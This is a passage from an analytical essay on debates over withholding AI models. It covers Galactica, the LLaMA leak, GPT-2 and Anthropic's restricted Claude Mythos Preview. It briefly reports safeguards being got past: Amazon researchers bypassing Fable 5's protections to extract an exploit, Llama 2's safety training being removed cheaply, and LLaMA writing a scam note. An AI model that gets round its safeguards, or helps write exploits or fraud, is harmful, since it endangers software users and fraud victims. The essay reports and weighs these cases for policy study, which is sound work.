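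These critics worried that if researchers exaggerated, people could ignore a later warning that deserved attention. They also worried that exaggerated hopes could lead to an "AI winter", when disappointed funders withdraw. Some suspected OpenAI of using the warning to attract investors.

Shevlane replied that OpenAI had to address a wider audience because the research community could not deal with misuse alone. He also thought researchers were selective about what they wanted the public to know. They were happy to say that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, but saying that rapid progress was itself a danger was much more controversial. "Tyler", a doctoral student at Cambridge, told him that researchers talked about AI risk differently in public than they did quietly among themselves.

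In response to a suggestion that AI lip-reading could be used for surveillance, one researcher complained that scientists using it to help patients with impaired speech would struggle to raise funds. The complaint reflects a financial interest, but the patients also stood to benefit from the research.

### Interviews with other developers

People outside the research community used similar arguments. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied developers of free software for deepfakes, videos that place one person's face on another's body. Widder later noted in Stack Overflow's *can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) that most deepfakes online are pornography of women who did not consent. In a summary of a talk, Coraline Ada Ehmke lists four justifications the developers gave. They appealed to openness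 and to the freedom to use software for any purpose, compared technology to a hammer, and called its development inevitable. The last two justifications resemble Noel's comparison to a pen and Elliot's reason for continuing.

The appeal to freedom differs from the claim that developers are powerless. According to Stack Overflow, the Free Software Foundation opposes even licences that forbid using software for torture. It argues that nobody could enforce such terms and that many competing ethical bans would drive people to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative accepts that giving everyone freedom includes giving it to evil people. Stating this position is not strong evidence of principle. A principled supporter would admit that harm may follow and still support openness, but the position also spares developers from policing their users.

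Later interviews suggest that people also disclaim responsibility for reasons other than open publication. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about systems built from many separate components. The engineers took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled, so they could overlook harm elsewhere. This supports Shevlane's view that how work is organised shapes what people feel responsible for. It also suggests that replacing open weights with a paid interface would not necessarily make everyone involved feel more responsible.

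*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) used interviews to study 14 open language-model projects, starting its search from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. This sample can help explain why people open their models, but not how their reasons differ from those of people who kept similar models private.

### Whether it is fair to call the arguments convenient

Shevlane found that opponents of limits mostly argued that limits would fail and seldom argued that AI was safe. He did not accuse his interviewees of lying, and he accepted that some of their objections to conference ethics rules identified real weaknesses. He also wrote that the publication system had already created researchers' lack of accountability, so they did not need to invent it. He called his explanation for the field's neglect of secrecy "one half cynical", because secrecy is often against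 researchers' interests, but he also thought that nobody can govern a technology without learning about its risks.

A convenient argument is weak evidence of a researcher's motive if sincere and self-interested researchers would both make it. Elliot admitted to doing harmful work, but spoke under a pseudonym and continued the work, so the admission went less against self-interest than it may seem.

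"Jan", a language researcher, had stayed out of computer vision because of its use in facial recognition, which is slightly better evidence of principle. Shevlane doubted that such choices achieve much, since methods developed for language also work on images. Jan's choice could still be principled, however, and it meant giving up at least some opportunities. "Charlie", a doctoral student at a large North American laboratory, disagreed with those who call technology a mere tool, and pointed to economic forces that nobody controls. Researchers with similar careers reached different conclusions, so career interests alone cannot explain what they believed.

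Shevlane suggested that AI research might be safer if companies kept their methods secret, sold access to their models and answered to government regulators. The same standard applies to him, since that arrangement would suit his new employer at least as well as open publication suits academics. He acknowledged the risk that companies would not build AI safely and that governments would not make them.

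## Reactions to Galactica's withdrawal and the LLaMA leak

Shevlane noticed that AI researchers readily said in public that their systems fail, but were much less willing to say that rapid progress was itself a danger. Reactions to two Meta releases fit that pattern. In November 2022, scientists attacked Meta's openly released model Galactica because it wrote convincing nonsense. Three months later, Meta offered a more capable model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers. Someone leaked it within about a week, and several prominent researchers thought its spread was acceptable or even welcome.

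### Galactica's errors and its critics

Galactica was a language model for science. Papers with Code, a small team at Meta, trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from papers, textbooks, encyclopedias and similar sources. It could draft articles, suggest citations, solve equations and describe what a protein does. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues introduced it in *Galactica* (2022) and reported that the largest version scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size.

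Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on 15 November 2022, and users were posting its mistakes within hours. Galactica wrote about the history of bears in space as fluently as it wrote about proteins. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that it credited real scientists with nonexistent papers. It also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found 85% of Galactica's encyclopedia article about him to be wrong.

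Some critics objected mainly to how Meta had described the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* quoted the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who complained that the model pretended to be a gateway to knowledge but was a "random bullshit generator". The linguist Emily Bender called it pseudoscience, because a language model learns how words are distributed and has no access to truth. Neither criticism implies that letting people download the model was harmful.

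Others worried about what would happen once people used Galactica. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, expected its text to slip into scientific submissions, where it would be hard to detect. Researchers would receive citations for papers they had never written, and later papers would copy the false references. He thought a warning about errors would not be enough. Marcus feared a "tipping point" in the spread of misinformation unless someone stopped the model. Researchers themselves were making these arguments about the risks of a release.

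Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He admired the research and deplored the abuse of its researchers, but wished Meta had assessed benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demonstration, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also thought distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction. Stability AI had met little criticism when it released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards. Ng did not think it necessarily unfair to hold a large company with a poor record to a higher standard.

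### How Meta's researchers answered

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had promoted Galactica on the day it launched, saying it would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas. After the demonstration closed, he wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022) that Meta had itself decided to close the demonstration and could not blame outsiders for testing a public tool.

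LeCun replied in the comments that Galactica was a research project and a kind of predictive keyboard, and that its critics had greatly overestimated the risk and underrated the benefits. He said that most of them had never tried it, and that some had asked it about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then announced that it would destroy society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab others with them. In the same discussion, however, he said he was scared of machine guns in the wrong hands, including those of average citizens. He therefore accepted that some technologies are too dangerous for everyone to have, and his defence of Galactica depended on the factual claim that it was not one of them.

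Gelman's position is harder to explain by self-interest. He disliked LeCun's attitude but wanted Meta to restore the Galactica demo so that more people could experiment with it. He also wrote that his own statistical software could help casinos target gambling addicts, and that he did not know whether his research had done more good than harm.

Ross Taylor, who led the project, later said in an account that Willison (2023) reproduced that his eight-person team was overstretched and released the demonstration without proper checks. The team wanted people to see the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers, but also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, because such questions are useful for further training. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor told Lambert that his team had hoped to be first, ahead of the much larger OpenAI,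 and that a demonstration was a fast way to collect information. Openness and competition both gave the team reason to release the demonstration, so the release itself is little evidence of either motive.

There are conflicting accounts of Galactica's withdrawal. LeCun said that the team was so distraught that it closed the demonstration without instruction from management or the publicity department. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the purpose of the withdrawal was to make sure nobody was misled. Taylor told Lambert that he was not sure he could discuss the reasons, but that people would be astonished if they knew them.

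### What Meta withdrew and what it left online

Meta withdrew only the demonstration. It said in November 2022 that the models were still available to researchers, and the launch announcement had already included an invitation to "get weights", as The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline* shows. On 18 November, a staff member at Hugging Face, the site that hosted the files, switched off a box for trying the model there, according to the change history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022). In July 2026 anyone could still download the weights of the largest version from Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* under a licence that forbids commercial use, and users had done so 701 times in the previous month.

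Meta withdrew Galactica's public demonstration but left the model available to download, which was the reverse of structured access. If the danger was that somebody would mass-produce fake science, they could still do so with the downloaded model, where Meta could not monitor them. Withdrawing the demonstration makes more sense if the danger was that casual readers would believe its output, since few of them could run a model with 120 billion parameters. It also makes sense as a way to end bad publicity.

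Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts. A year after that, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, while Galactica had become a curiosity. So even if fabricated citations have since become common, Galactica is unlikely to be the main cause, and its withdrawal cannot have done much to prevent them. Black and Marcus may have been right that such models would harm science, but they were wrong to expect so much of that harm to come from Galactica.

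### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, although GPT-3 was more than thirteen times as large. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case and allowed only non-commercial research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to a company statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

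LeCun gave a different reason for the application form. When someone asked why it was necessary, he answered that Meta had made Galactica available to everyone and that people "threw vitriol at our face." By his account, Meta limited access because of this criticism, not because he saw any danger in the model. Someone who saw only the form could not have known which reason was behind it.

On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link through which anyone could download the LLaMA weights. Shawn Presser (2023), an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, said the leaked files accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. By his account, he publicised that link and Meta disabled it within two hours. He also said he spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

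Meta did not deny the leak. It asked websites to remove copies on copyright grounds and said that its approach to releasing the model still balanced "responsibility and openness". The limit on access depended on everyone keeping an agreement, and one approved applicant and one volunteer with free storage had defeated it. The NSA's voluntary scheme for cryptography papers had failed in the same way.

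### What people built in the next few weeks

LLaMA was a raw model that continued text rather than answering questions as ChatGPT does. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, published in The Verge, compared it to an unfurnished apartment block. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, expected the cost of computers to be the main obstacle to using it.

That obstacle shrank quickly. A computer usually stores each weight in 16 bits, so the largest version's 65 billion weights fill 130 gigabytes. Storing them less precisely, in 8 bits each, halves this to 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single specialised processor that people could rent for a few dollars an hour. At 4 bits, the 13-billion-parameter version needs only 6.5 gigabytes. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from Ng's company, reported that one user had run the largest version on a single processor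 and that Simon Willison had run the 13-billion version on a laptop.

A team at Stanford trained LLaMA further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. Presser had guessed that a clever group might manage something like this within a year or so, but it took only weeks. The team put a demonstration online but soon removed it because of false answers and rising costs. It also withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta. This may have been caution, or the team may only have been respecting Meta's licence.

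Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users then prompted to write hate speech. He said he had obtained the model legitimately. If so, the leak did not cause that misuse, and Meta's approval process did not prevent it.

### Arguments over the leak

Jeffrey Ladish, a computer security researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who checked the leaked files against the official ones, thought open systems were good on balance because they kept OpenAI and a few others from gaining a monopoly. Presser predicted, without offering data, that benefits would outweigh harms by at least ten to one, though he also described how a scammer might connect such a model to a telephone and cheat grandmothers all day.

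Biderman criticised the leak although her laboratory builds open models. She argued that companies would share less with academics if people ignored the terms of a release made in good faith. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also warned users not to upload the weights. His company gains from open models but could have faced legal trouble for hosting leaked ones, so his warning is less informative than hers.

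In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study exaggerated claims about AI, pointed out that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years. They knew of no documented malicious use of those models outside a research study. People had misused language models to cheat on homework or flood a science-fiction magazine with stories, but they did so to save time or earn money rather than to hurt anyone, and could use closed models just as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that propaganda was already cheap to write and that spreading it was the hard part. Kapoor later led the work on marginal risk.

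They then made a prediction that could be proved wrong. They said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use remained absent over the next few months. Evidence that criminals had used models to write malware for real attacks, or that open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT did, would count against openness. Few other participants in the dispute said what would change their minds. They had also cited a theory that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, to select gullible victims. When the researcher Jenna Burrell objected that its assumptions did not match how people use the internet in Nigeria, they added a note accepting her objection.

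### The senators' letter

Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). They conceded that open models help outsiders find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have foreseen the leak and had apparently not seriously assessed the risk. They asked how Meta had vetted applicants and whether it had considered offering a controlled interface instead of sharing the weights.

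Their best evidence was that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. This showed what LLaMA could do, but not that anyone had lost money. After three months, the only uses of LLaMA they could cite were automated conversations on the dating service Tinder and Stanford's abandoned demonstration. For malware, phishing and financial fraud, they cited ChatGPT, a closed model. They also misreported a statistic, writing that sexual deepfakes feature women 96% of the time. According to the headline of the article they cited, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

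Several experts replied in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because it was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. He preferred to regulate what people do with models. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, said that spammers had much cheaper methods, though he also ran a company that was building open models patterned on LLaMA. William Falcon, the head of another AI company, said, without giving evidence, that it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together.

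Manning and Presser both supported wide access but differed on how novel LLaMA was. The largest earlier open model that they mentioned had 20 billion parameters. Manning thought the increase to about 60 billion was undramatic, while Presser called LLaMA "a huge leap". If similar models were already available, the leak added little danger and little benefit. Neither man treated the model as revolutionary when listing its uses and ordinary when listing its risks, but anyone who borrowed arguments from both would be judging the evidence unevenly in this way.

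### The predictions and later evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor's test works only if people would notice malicious use. The sociologist Matthew Salganik raised this problem with them, writing that biologists who count wild animals give extra weight to species that are hard to see, and that malicious users may likewise be harder to detect than cheating students. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that detection software that is unreliable on a single text can still estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written.

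That is true in principle. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts but wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and that it flags 59,000 posts out of a million. If a share *p* of the posts is machine-written, then

0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.059, so *p* = 0.01, or 1%.

But if the detector really flags 6% of human posts, human writing alone could account for all 59,000, so an error of one percentage point makes the estimate worthless. The method also needs a collection of texts to examine. Social media companies have one, but outsiders cannot inspect private emails or telephone calls this way. Even a correct count would not show which texts came from LLaMA.

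The table compares what people feared in 2023 with evidence reported up to 2026.

| Fear | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People will remove safeguards | A team stripped the safety training from Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200 | How often people have done this in order to cause harm |
| Sexual images of real people | Kapoor and colleagues found documented victims in 2024 | How many victims there would have been with older tools; LLaMA wrote only text, so image models did this harm |
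| Fraud and spam | Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no malicious case in March 2023, and the senators named no victim in June | Victims seldom know what wrote a message, and nobody monitors models that run on private computers |
| Cyberattacks | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack with open models by early 2024 | Whether this remained true as open models improved |
| Military use against the licence | The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open models | What they added to its abilities |

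Sexual images are the clearest case of realised harm. The senators reported that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real people, and such images have identifiable victims who can complain. Fraud victims can also complain, but they usually cannot tell whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote to them. Researchers can therefore trace sexual harm to open models more easily than financial harm, but this does not mean that open models have done more sexual harm.

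The benefits are easier to see than the harms, since people who build something useful usually announce it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that some scientific questions, such as whether a language model forms an internal picture of the world, require access to the weights. Alpaca showed that a university group could cheaply turn a raw model into an assistant. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023 and a version for programming in August, and the numbers of open-weight models and developers have since grown faster than those of closed ones. But the number of models does not measure their value, and capability tests have the same limitation as a measure of damage.

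The leak caused little of this good or harm. Once Llama 2 was freely available, anyone who wanted such a model could get a better one legally. The leak gave the public access a little over four months earlier, unless it also influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2, which outsiders cannot know. Ladish's warning and Presser's hopes were mostly about what open models would do over many years, and the leak was a small part of that.

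The experience with LLaMA is also a poor guide to newer models. CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model then publicly available, but Meta compared it with GPT-3, a model from 2020. By 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones, and closed ones had found weaknesses in real cryptography. A model that can find such weaknesses might do a great deal of harm, even if LLaMA did almost none.

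### Who judged both cases by the same standard

LeCun defended open access to both Galactica and LLaMA, thought that critics exaggerated the danger of both, and said what kind of thing he would restrict. The senators noted that he had described open models as key to Meta's commercial success, so being consistent did not require him to go against his employer's interests in either case.

Meta's reasons for restricting LLaMA "to prevent misuse" while leaving Galactica's weights open to all are less clear. LLaMA was a better general writer and Galactica was built for science, which could justify the difference, but Meta does not seem to have made that argument. LeCun's explanation that the company wanted to avoid another scolding accounts for both decisions more simply.

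Ng's company also treated the two releases differently. Ng had wanted a fuller assessment before the Galactica demonstration. About four months later, the unsigned editorial comment in *Runaway LLaMA* acknowledged real risks of scams and propaganda but concluded that openness "creates more benefits all around". It did not address whether Meta had assessed those risks. Ng may not have written the comment, and by then nobody could withdraw the leaked weights. But the leak was relevant to his earlier proposal for limited-access trials, because Meta had just tried limited access.

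Researchers may have reacted differently to Galactica and LLaMA partly because the models could harm different people. Galactica threatened scientists' own literature with false papers and citations, while the spam and fraud that people feared from LLaMA would mostly have hurt others. LLaMA also gave researchers something they wanted. This fits the view that researchers worry more about risks to themselves, but expertise, rather than self-interest, could also explain the contrast. Scientists could recognise Galactica's errors at once because they knew the subjects, whereas they had no special knowledge of fraud. The people who attacked Galactica were mostly not the people who welcomed LLaMA, so the contrast does not show that anyone applied a double standard.

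Biderman and Gelman are better examples of people acting on principle. Biderman wanted open models but objected when someone obtained one by breaking an agreement. Gelman thought Meta had oversold Galactica but still wanted the public to have it. Each judged whether access was desirable separately from whether the people providing it had behaved well, and neither obviously stood to gain personally from doing so.

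## The charge that withholding a model is marketing

Laboratories that withhold a model are accused of calling it dangerous to make it sound impressive, much as critics accused Meta of overselling Galactica by opening it to the public. Researchers said this of OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019, and critics said it of Anthropic in 2026, when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. If the charge is true, some of the resistance to limits is reasonable distrust of the companies that propose them.

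### Why a warning sounds like a boast

A laboratory that wants to slow the spread of a dangerous ability must name something that its model can do, that could cause harm and that other available models cannot yet do. Shevlane called this the "identification problem". Scientists also earn credit for powerful new abilities, so a laboratory can hardly announce the danger without seeming to announce a breakthrough.

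Researchers are quick to doubt such announcements because their field advances in small steps. A conference paper's first and last authors get most of the credit, which discourages large teams from spending years on one project, so improvements build up over many papers. This makes it hard to say which paper made the technology dangerous. One researcher joked "So it's dangerous now" on Twitter, noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by only 0.8.

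University researchers also resented company laboratories, which they thought were better at promoting papers and got more than their share of citations. If the public saw GPT-2 as a breakthrough, OpenAI would get credit for methods that many others had developed. The critics therefore had an interest in calling the model ordinary, as OpenAI did in calling it remarkable.

The need to point to something new can also distort a warning about a model's risks. OpenAI wrote about fake text because GPT-2 was clearly better than earlier models at producing it. Language models could also help someone monitor other people's writing, but older models such as BERT did that about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent it.

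### The accusations against OpenAI

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, criticised OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), a blog post reproduced by Zeus News. He thought the model was good work, but that any of dozens of laboratories might produce something similar within a month or two, and he asked what withholding it would achieve. He thought OpenAI had probably arranged for the big newspaper stories to appear at the same moment as its announcement. The company had previously won coverage in the New York Times for showing that a learning system with the wrong goal will behave badly, a result he found unsurprising.

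The researcher Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait, and Lipton suspected that both sides were partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about misuse, and the model's fake articles could well have worried them. Lipton himself had taken the risk seriously since 2015, when he trained a model to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he objected that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion. His forecast was too confident, since a comparable public copy took six months to appear.

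Others were harsher. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

OpenAI caused particular anger by telling journalists about the model before it told researchers. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes how the company emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. EFF, a digital rights organisation, also reported that a few journalists had access to the full model before the research came out. Embargoes are ordinary in technology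 news, but reporters were less able than researchers to judge whether the model was new or dangerous, so favouring them made the charge of marketing more believable.

OpenAI's representatives later said they had been worried about text generators in general and were not sure that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. By then, journalists had written headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. The Next Web blamed both the journalists and OpenAI, which had discussed GPT-2 and a general question about publication in the same email.

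Howard answered the complaint that GPT-2 was not newsworthy by arguing that academics judge work by its technical novelty, while other people care about its effects. He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. One reader of Lipton's post, who had published on machine learning in the 1980s, had not known that computers could now write such long, coherent passages. A specialist and a member of the public could therefore honestly disagree about whether OpenAI had exaggerated.

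In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, set out the theory of a marketing motive more fully. He explained that editors prefer stories about dangerous AI and that OpenAI, then a non-profit, could turn publicity into donations. He admitted that outsiders could not rule out this motive. He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people involved, but that gives little assurance to readers who do not know them. He also argued that the field needed standards for releasing risky work even if OpenAI had acted out of greed, and that sarcasm from famous researchers taught students to dismiss the subject.

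### Claude Mythos Preview

Several people named in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic withheld the model so that defenders could repair important software before then.

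It said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that developers had already fixed. One, in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to take complete control of a computer.

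Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that 99% of the flaws had not been fixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A hash prevents a company from inventing its evidence later, but does not show that the flaw is real.

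*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence. Much of it concerned how well the model writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports one comparison using flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

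Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

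### What critics and supporters said

Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety at OpenAI before becoming chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. She also argued that withholding the model stopped experts from checking the claims, while letting Anthropic present its refusal to release it as a public service.

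Bruce Schneier, who had worked on the Harvard study of rediscovered software flaws, agreed about the false alarms. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he noted that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of them. But he called the published successes a "highlight reel" because Anthropic had not said how many mistaken reports the model produced before filtering. Researchers testing similar models had found that some that caught nearly every real flaw also reported flaws in sound code.

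As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections when the thing being sought is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files contain a serious flaw and a model finds 90 of them. Experts must read 189 reports if the model also flags 1% of the sound files, but 2,070 if it flags 20%. The higher rate makes the model far less useful to both defenders and attackers.

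*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes a weaker objection. It complains that the 244-page document accompanying the model gives no count of the flaws, and calls the group of partners "regulatory capture". The missing count is a fair criticism of that document, but Anthropic had put its technical evidence in the separate post by Carlini and colleagues.

Gary Marcus, who had criticised Galactica in 2022, was at first undecided. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was less dangerous than Anthropic said but credited the company with "admirable restraint". A friend told him that nobody could tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and that governments should therefore oversee releases. Marcus had wanted an international agency for AI for three years, so he could draw the same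 conclusion whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating.

Some people with software experience found the caution reasonable. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but thought the risk was credible this time. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and found that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old. He also quoted the maintainers of Linux and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had recently begun to receive many good AI-written reports of flaws.

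Those maintainers were independent, but they were describing reports from tools that people already had. Their experience supports Anthropic's claim that AI was changing computer security more than it supports the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Peter Swire, whose model of disclosure distinguishes help to attackers from help to defenders, told Scientific American that many of his fellow professors of cybersecurity considered it "more of the same". He called the announcement a public relations success.

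### Whether the claims survived outside testing

If Anthropic's warning had been mostly marketing, outside tests of the model would probably have made it look weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. However, the simulated networks it attacked had few of the defences that real ones have. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

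A broader review in June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models write exploits, and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Anthropic created one of the four tests that contributed most to the result, and the UK institute created another, so the finding did not rest only on Anthropic's own measurements.

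Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money spent on them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test an older model on the same code with the same budget.

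Curl came close to such a test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than the earlier tools. Yet curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both thought it produced few false alarms. This partly answers Khlaaf and Schneier, although users' impressions are not a measured rate of false alarms.

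Partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared the model to an elite security researcher, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's testing in under three weeks. The partners knew their own software well, but they had received the model free, and several sell security products or access to Anthropic's models.

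The best-supported part of the warning is therefore the model's skill at writing exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named this skill in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. They wrote after the first criticisms, but Anthropic had already emphasised exploits in April.

### Whether rivals and small models matched it

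Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that no disaster had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one that partners received. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on newer, harder tests. GPT-5.5 did nearly match the early version, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was months rather than years. In June Anthropic itself expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

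The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This is evidence against treating models' ability to find flaws as a new danger. But recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than searching an entire operating system for it, and an attacker still has to write an exploit.

Anthropic later argued that some of what its models did was ordinary. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a newer Mythos model with safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers got past those safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that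 every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic benefited in April from stressing how far its model exceeded others, and in June from showing that a particular bypass added nothing beyond what other models could already do. The two claims are compatible because the Amazon researchers had not unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities. But in June the company promptly published a comparison with existing tools, the kind of evidence Khlaaf had found missing in April.

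### What the restriction cost

Outsiders can only guess how much revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview. The company kept its strongest model from ordinary customers for two months, and many of them would probably have paid for it because it was good at programming in general. But if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, the restriction cost it less than it appeared to.

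Anthropic also sacrificed less than the $100 million face value of the credits. It set the model's price, so the credits cost it the computing and any sales they replaced, which may have been much less. Partners who came to depend on the model would then pay a high price for it. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) gives Fable 5's price as $10 and $50 per million tokens, two-fifths of what partners were to pay for Mythos Preview.

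Anthropic also gained attention, discussions with officials and close ties to some of the world's largest companies. Marcus wrote that its valuation leapt after the announcement, and Nolan reported that it filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before Fable 5 appeared. But investors might have valued the company more highly because it had built a better model. Showing that the warning raised the valuation would require knowing what investors would have paid if Anthropic had released the same model without one.

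### When similar models reached the public

Marcus lost patience after the June release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and noted that some of the same people had followed it with GPT-2. The dates support his suspicion that withholding the model was marketing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to partners only |
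| 2 June | It adds about 150 organisations and says that the safeguards for a public release do not yet exist |
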